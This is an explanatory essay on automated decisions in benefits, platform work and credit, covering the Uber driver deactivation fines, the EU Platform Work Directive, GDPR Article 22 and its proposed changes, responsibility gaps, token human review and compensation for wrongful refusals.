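Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The autopilot had handled the easy part of the flight, but when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, it switched itself off and left the pilots to handle the emergency. They had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and they let the aircraft stall and never recovered.

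Automation may weaken people's judgement more than their routine skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound, even though they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a benefits official can quickly relearn a form, so the greater risk is probably that they forget what a suspicious payslip looks like.

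Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of skill loss among doctors within months of the introduction of AI for colonoscopies. Doctors at four Polish centres had started to use AI that marks possible growths on the video during some examinations. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so something else may explain the fall, but a fall of that size among experienced doctors is worrying.

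In the customer-support study, by contrast, staff who had been using the AI assistant still worked faster when it broke down than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. The results may differ because a suggested reply shows a beginner how to handle a problem, whereas a box around a growth doesn't teach a doctor how to search for one. Neither study tested this explanation.

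When a decision is fully automated, staff normally see neither the case nor the answer, so they can't learn from the software or get practice at deciding cases. Staff turnover makes this worse. If a fifth of the officials in the invented office leave each year and new recruits replace them, after three years about half the officials will never have decided an application there.

### The Uber drivers' complaint

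Software made decisions about Uber drivers' livelihoods. In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered what Uber told drivers, where it sent their data and how it disconnected them from the platform. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. It issued its decision on the disconnections in August 2026.

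Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that it suspended drivers it flagged for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. A driver avoiding a closed road could look much like one inflating a fare. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the regulator, sometimes to automatic permanent deactivation.

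The regulator found that no human took part in these decisions between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. It set the fine of €824,990,000 as a fraction of Uber's turnover. The trade publication PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, drivers could dispute them, and it never permanently closed the suspended accounts without human review. It also says few drivers were affected, since only 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

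That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out temporary suspensions, which the regulator also found unlawful. The regulator has published no total, so the number of drivers affected is unclear. Even a brief suspension can be serious for someone who has to pay for a car whether or not they can use it for work.

An earlier Dutch case raises doubts about what Uber's human review involved. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software had flagged possible fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The case shows why a company's statement that people were involved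 isn't enough to establish meaningful review, though it doesn't settle whether Uber automated permanent deactivations for low ratings.

The appeal could take years, because Uber is still fighting the fines from 2023 and 2024. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, fines worth close to 40% of the total announced under the EU's data protection law. Even if the fine is upheld, it won't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. A proposal before the European Parliament could make similar claims harder to prove by letting companies refuse some requests for personal data that workers want as evidence in employment disputes.

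Automated deactivation also affects workers who keep their accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, where drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but so many reversals suggest that the algorithms deactivate people on weak evidence.

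### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally damaging. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must let the worker discuss it with someone who has the training and authority to explain it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation, and must take steps to prevent a repeat. Some of these rights don't cover self-employed people whom another EU law already protects as business users.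 Platforms also may not use software to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union.

Under these rules, somebody would have to consider the driver's detour before suspending him, and could check whether the road was closed. But the directive requires only that "a human being" take the decision. The people who oversee and evaluate the system must have competence, training and the power to override the software, but the directive doesn't expressly require the same of the person who approves a suspension. A platform might therefore try to comply with a token review. National laws could prevent this by extending those requirements to the person who approves the suspension.

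Software may also continue to set pay and assign jobs. A platform could leave a driver's account open but send him hardly any work, and courts would have to decide whether that was as damaging as a suspension. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The directive also doesn't cover ordinary employers, so it wouldn't apply to a warehouse that let software dismiss its staff.

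The public also has an interest in the rule, which has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault, a platform may need to suspend the driver within minutes. It can comply by keeping someone on duty at all hours, which is a modest expense for a large company but could be a heavy one for a small company.

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most EU countries are late. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft law. France, where the Uber complaint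 began, was preparing one.

The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to court, and in 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive that protects whistle-blowers. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that unions expect some countries to weaken existing labour laws. The platform work directive forbids governments to use it as a reason to reduce platform workers' existing protection.

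### Giving staff the power to act

An official who hears from a wrongly refused client should be able to help. The invented office could let officials order a month's provisional payment while a colleague checks the file. As with payments that continue during an appeal, this does more good than harm if at least one in seven of the people who receive it is eligible. About one in fourteen refusals is wrong, so officials would need to pick eligible clients only about twice as often as random selection would. An official who has just spoken to a client and looked at her payslip should be able to do that.

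Officials should also be able to pause one type of refusal without asking a manager. The update that doubled the recorded income of people paid every four weeks caused 28 extra refusals a week, or between five and six each working day, so stopping it a day earlier would have prevented about 112 points of harm. If there were no fault, a day's pause would send about eight refusals to officials for review, a loss of about four points. Pausing would therefore be worthwhile even if only one pause in 20 uncovered a fault, as long as the reviewers caught the errors. Offices should not require proof of a fault before anyone may pause the system.

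Staff will use these powers only if doing so is safe for them. The directive protects the people who oversee a platform's software from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. It also forbids platforms from dismissing workers for using their rights under it. If a worker shows facts suggesting this happened, the platform must prove it had another reason. This protection does little if managers judge officials by how quickly they close files or how rarely they disagree with the software.

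Reports of faults also need to reach someone who doesn't depend on the promised savings, and that person should have to respond by a fixed date. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer, correctly identified the fault in Robodebt and warned the head of her department. Nothing obliged the department to act, and Robodebt continued until late 2019.

Since discretion moves to the designers, experienced caseworkers should help design the system. The directive requires platforms to seek workers' views when assessing the risks of processing their data, and to inform and consult workers' representatives before substantially changing automated systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. A benefits office could go further and keep two or three caseworkers on the design team after the launch, with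 time set aside for the work. They would know that a seasonal worker's best month is a poor guide to her usual income, which a designer might learn only from a successful appeal.

Finally, staff need enough practice to take over when the system fails. Suppose the invented office keeps six officials, and each decides ten ordinary applications a week before seeing the software's answer. Over 45 working weeks they would decide 2,700 files, which at 20 minutes each takes 900 hours, or about half of one official's year. The office could also audit the software by comparing its answers with the officials' answers on these files. If a fault affects one decision in 900, a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case.

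Practice can't make up for a shortage of people. If the software stopped working altogether, deciding all 1,920 applications a week would take about 20 officials, so the office should choose in advance which applicants to pay provisionally and which to keep waiting.

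## Who is responsible and what the law requires

Suppose the benefits office refuses a seasonal worker who qualifies, because its software treated her best month's pay as her usual income. She falls behind on her rent and wants someone held responsible for the refusal. But no official reviewed her case, so nobody made the mistake in the ordinary sense.

On a slide in a 1979 presentation, IBM warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must never make a management decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze discusses that warning in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the Blog of the APA, and explains why blame is so hard to assign.

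### The responsibility gap

On a standard philosophical view, people are responsible for a harm only if they controlled the actions that caused it and could have known what they were doing. Both conditions seem to fail in the seasonal worker's case. Nobody approved her refusal, so nobody directly controlled it, and the designers of a complex model may have been unable to predict what it would do with her payslips. The software isn't a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either. Philosophers call this situation, in which somebody should answer for a harm but nobody clearly meets the conditions for responsibility, the responsibility gap.

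The problem is worse in large organisations, where dozens of people may have written, bought, configured and run the software. Even if several of them had some control and knowledge, each may have contributed so little that it seems unfair to blame any of them for the whole harm. Goetze adds that greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because even a very accurate system makes some errors.

The gap in responsibility is narrower than it first appears, because people can be responsible for a harm without having chosen its victim. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes doesn't know who will be hit, but it knows that worn brakes can cause crashes, and it controls whether the lorries leave the depot. Similarly, an office that launches software controls whether the software runs and for whom, and can often foresee the kinds of error it will make.

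Suppose the office bought its software from a vendor, which had tested the income calculation only on people with monthly salaries. The office never asked for error rates by group. Shortly before launch, a manager read a test report showing that the software wrongly refused 28% of eligible people with irregular incomes, and launched it for everyone anyway.

| | What they controlled | What they knew or could have learned | What they answer for |
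|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the software calculates income | It had never tested irregular incomes | Selling the software without a warning |
| Office | Whether to use the software, and for whom | Error rates by group, if it had asked | Buying without checking, and putting things right for her |
| Manager | The launch | The 28% in the report | Launching despite the report |

The manager had never heard of this woman but is still to blame, having known that the software would wrongly refuse about 1,400 people like her. If a minister had set the launch date and overruled the manager's objections, the minister would bear most of the blame.

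Not having read such a report would be a weak excuse. If officials had tried the software on 50 eligible people with irregular incomes, they would have expected about 14 wrongful refusals, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in ten million. An office that skips such a small test is responsible for not knowing about the errors.

A person's responsibility doesn't have to shrink because others share it. The manager's recklessness is no smaller because the vendor was careless too. But the woman should recover her loss only once, however many people are to blame. She could claim all of it from the office, which could then recover part of it from the vendor, so she wouldn't have to find out who wrote which part of the code.

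### Repair without blame

Some errors leave a gap in responsibility. If a fault makes software misread one payslip in 10,000, auditors would have to check about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding an example, which would take about 10,000 hours. An office that didn't do this has not been careless, but the person whose payslip was misread is just as short of money as if it had been.

Goetze argues that people can have a duty to take responsibility even when they are not at fault. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, people expect the parent to apologise, explain and help to put things right, though they don't blame the parent as if the parent had thrown the stone. Goetze traces this duty to "moral entanglement", a relationship in which a person's identity is so bound up with someone or something else that it is unclear where the person's own agency ends. Developers and the employees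 who deploy and maintain software are entangled with it through their professional roles. They should explain its decisions, replace it if nobody can explain them, apologise to people wronged by its decisions and do what they can to fix the errors.

The comparison with parents is a better argument for expecting an apology than for expecting payment. A junior programmer may well feel personally connected to the software, but shouldn't have to pay a stranger's rent. Asking staff to apologise for decisions they couldn't prevent could also turn them into the "moral crumple zones" that Elish describes. A simpler reason for the office to pay for the mistakes is that it chose automation and keeps the savings.

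In the 1990s the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed something similar for vendors. She argued that software developers should be strictly liable for their products even when they have done nothing wrong, as makers of hazardous materials can be. But if an organisation pays only for the errors that come to light, strict liability gives it a reason not to look for them. Outside audits would weaken that incentive.

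### The European prohibition and its exceptions

Philosophers haven't settled who is to blame for an automated decision, but the law gives most of the duties to the organisation that uses people's data to make it. In 1978 France forbade courts to rely on automated processing alone for a decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The EU extended the rule beyond courts in 1995, and since May 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Rijo recounts.

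Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

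The article gives people a "right" not to be subject to these decisions, but European regulators read it as a prohibition. If it were only a right to object, an organisation could automate every decision and exempt the few who complained. Under a prohibition, an organisation that automates a decision without a valid ground breaks the law, even if nobody complains.

The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused an applicant in Germany after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the bureau had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not the bureau, had made the decision.

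The Court of Justice disagreed because the German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau wouldn't have had to explain it. A score therefore counts as an automated decision when the organisation receiving it relies heavily on it.

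The Court's ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. Even if a clerk at the bank signs each refusal, the bureau's score can fall under the prohibition. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that an agency produces for its own officials, although the case concerned two separate companies. The Court left national courts to decide how much reliance on a score is too much.

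### The UK, California and Colorado

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with a general permission. An organisation can now make significant automated decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it provides safeguards. The old restrictions broadly remain for sensitive data.

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply to larger businesses, not government agencies, so the invented benefits office would have no duties under them. They also leave out much of the data that banks hold, because federal financial privacy law covers it.

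| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Have one of the three grounds, tell people about the automated decisions and assess the risks | Have a lawful basis for using the data, tell people about the automated decisions and assess the risks | Give notice, assess the risks and offer an opt-out, unless an exception applies |
| When deciding | Use sensitive data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest | Follow similar limits on sensitive data | Use another process for people who have opted out |
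| After the decision | Explain it on request, and provide human intervention and a way to contest it | Tell the person about it, and provide human intervention and a way to contest it | Explain on request how the system reached the outcome |

The EU has the strictest conditions for when a decision may be fully automated. An office there would normally need a law authorising the practice before it could automatically refuse the seasonal worker the benefit, so legislators would have to consider it first. A British office would need only its ordinary legal power to run the benefit, but it would have to give her much the same opportunities to challenge the refusal. The EU also has the best-defined duty to explain decisions, because of the Court's ruling in the Austrian phone contract case.

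Of the three, only California gives people a general right to opt out in advance, but a business doesn't have to offer this if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, since only some of the people they refuse will appeal. Their applicants would then have no right to have a person make the initial decision.

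Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems every year. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. It still requires organisations to give notice, explain adverse decisions, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide human review. It covers software that materially influences a decision, so an organisation can't avoid it just by having a person sign off.

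### Changes under way in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law. The proposal would have reworded the article to state when organisations may make automated decisions. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

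A second change could matter more in practice. The Commission wanted an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Suppose a lender receives 200 applications a day. At 20 minutes each, nine loan officers could decide them all, so on a strict reading automation isn't necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could automate the decisions anyway.

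The governments' drafts reversed the first change but kept much of the second. The April *Explanatory Note* from the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But the accompanying recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law, would still let a company call automation necessary when a person could have made the decision. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) took the same approach. This would considerably loosen the rules for lenders and insurers, which can rely on contracts, but would make little difference to a benefits agency, which normally relies on a law.

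The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. By late October it had not done so, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form. The campaign group Liberties thinks the Parliament may be more willing than the Council to reduce protections.

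EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which no longer looks achievable. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), many governments complained that the Commission hadn't supplied an impact assessment. The complaint was reasonable, because nobody has published an estimate of how many more decisions companies would automate under the looser test.

The EU has already delayed another set of protections. Its AI Act of 2024 classes many systems used for benefits, credit and employment as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use them will have to assign trained people to that oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in June the Council gave final approval to changes that delay them, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light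 for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The delay gives companies time to prepare, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. But clients bear the risk in the meantime. Over the 16-month delay, the software at the invented office would wrongly refuse about 2,800 people.

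### How the law rewards token review

The main duties under Article 22, the UK's rules and California's rules apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. This is a weakness in all three, because an organisation can avoid the duties by adding a reviewer. That is a fair exchange if the review is careful, but organisations have an incentive to make it only look careful, because that costs far less.

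At the invented office, reviewing all 30,300 refusals properly would take 10,100 hours a year, while approving each one after a ten-second glance would take 84. A glance isn't meaningful involvement under any of the three sets of rules, but a regulator would have to discover that the reviewer was only glancing. Until then, by labelling the decisions as human, the office could avoid duties it would have if it admitted that nobody reviewed them, and clients could lose their rights to an explanation and a human appeal.

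Sargeant and colleagues warn that if human involvement fails to protect people, the laws that depend on it may be inadequate too. The legal distinction between fully and partly automated decisions also matches the risks poorly, because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius observes, many risks of discrimination are much the same for both.

Lawmakers can define human involvement more strictly. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In the UK, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. These definitions help, but a regulator still has to find out whether reviewers weigh the cases.

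The office could test whether reviewers catch errors by mixing 100 files with known wrongful refusals into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct. Reviewers as good as those in the earlier examples would correct about 50, while someone who approved every decision would correct none. If the law required the office to run this test and report the result, the office could no longer easily avoid the rules by appointing a token reviewer. The office would have to use invented applicants or closed cases, so that no real person waited for a decision because of the test.

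### Duties based on the effect on the person

Another approach is to base the duties on how a decision affects someone. The seasonal worker needs a notice, a reason and a way to appeal whether software refused her, an official refused her, or an official approved the software's proposal. US lending law has worked this way since the 1970s. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons, or explain how to get them, even if a person clicked "approve" on the software's decision.

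The AI Act's high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so software that assesses eligibility for benefits can be high-risk even if an official makes the final decision.

Duties based on effect are more expensive because they cover more decisions. If staff at the invented office decided every application, they would refuse about 31,300 people a year. At five minutes per refusal, writing reasons would take about 2,600 hours a year, or the work of one and a half officials. That seems a reasonable expense for decisions about people's income. The same duty would be harder to justify for a landlord with two flats, so lawmakers might need to set lighter duties for very small organisations.

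They would also have to decide which effects are serious enough. A refused benefit qualifies, but Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many small decisions can add up. If online shops regularly charge poorer customers a little more, the total over several years might be a serious harm even if no single price is. Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers rules for each sector to one set for all AI, because different values are at stake in each. Sector rules can set more suitable thresholds, but they leave gaps between sectors.

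Another objection is that an organisation loses a legal reason to keep a good reviewer if its duties are the same with or without one. Lawmakers could answer this by giving every seriously affected person a notice, reasons and an appeal, and by adding duties for organisations that rely heavily on software. These could include regular audits and publishing error rates for each group. As in the SCHUFA ruling, the test would be how far outcomes depend on the software, so having a person sign off on decisions wouldn't remove the extra duties. An organisation could reduce them by showing that its reviewers catch mistakes, for instance by testing them with planted errors.

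### Whether compensation reaches the people harmed

If the seasonal worker wins her appeal, she should get the benefit she missed. But that payment would not compensate her for the late fees on her rent, the interest on money she borrowed or the distress of nearly losing her home.

The GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of its rules. It also partly addresses the responsibility gap, because an organisation must prove that it was in no way responsible to avoid liability. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that claimants must show the breach caused actual damage, though the damage needn't be serious.

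A wrong decision doesn't always breach data protection law. Suppose a law authorised a benefits office's software, the office provided every safeguard, and the software recorded a claimant's pay correctly but chose the wrong month to represent it. Refusing her benefits would be wrong under benefits law, but she might have no claim under data protection law.

Suing the vendor would be difficult too. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, much as Nissenbaum proposed. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured by defective medical software could be compensated. But they don't cover purely financial loss, such as the seasonal worker's lost income. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it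 in 2025.

People in California can't sue a business for breaking the state's rules on automated decisions, because its privacy law allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Penalties such as the Uber fine may deter other companies, but they don't compensate the people harmed.

Claimants also need evidence, and in Europe they often get it by asking for the data an organisation holds about them. Turki reports that the European Trade Union Institute argues the Digital Omnibus would weaken all workers' data protection rights. The Council's May draft would let an organisation refuse a request if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, such as an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company could try to use that wording against someone who was only gathering evidence for a claim,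 although the company would have to prove the abusive intention.

Even a successful lawsuit may help few of the people harmed, as happened with Michigan's MiDAS settlement. Australia helped far more people by refunding Robodebt payments without making each person sue.

An organisation that knows whom it has wronged can pay them without waiting for claims. Suppose the invented office pays 300 for each wrongful refusal, on top of the missed benefit. Paying only the 420 wrongly refused people who appeal would cost 126,000, while finding and paying all 2,100 would cost 630,000. The office would save 504,000 by leaving the other 1,680 people uncompensated.

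Finding all of them would mean re-examining every refusal. The office could start more cheaply by paying the 1,000 people affected by the same error as the seasonal worker, which would cost 300,000. It can find these people after her appeal. A law could require these payments whenever an appeal reveals a repeated error, and let the office recover the money from the vendor if the vendor caused the error.
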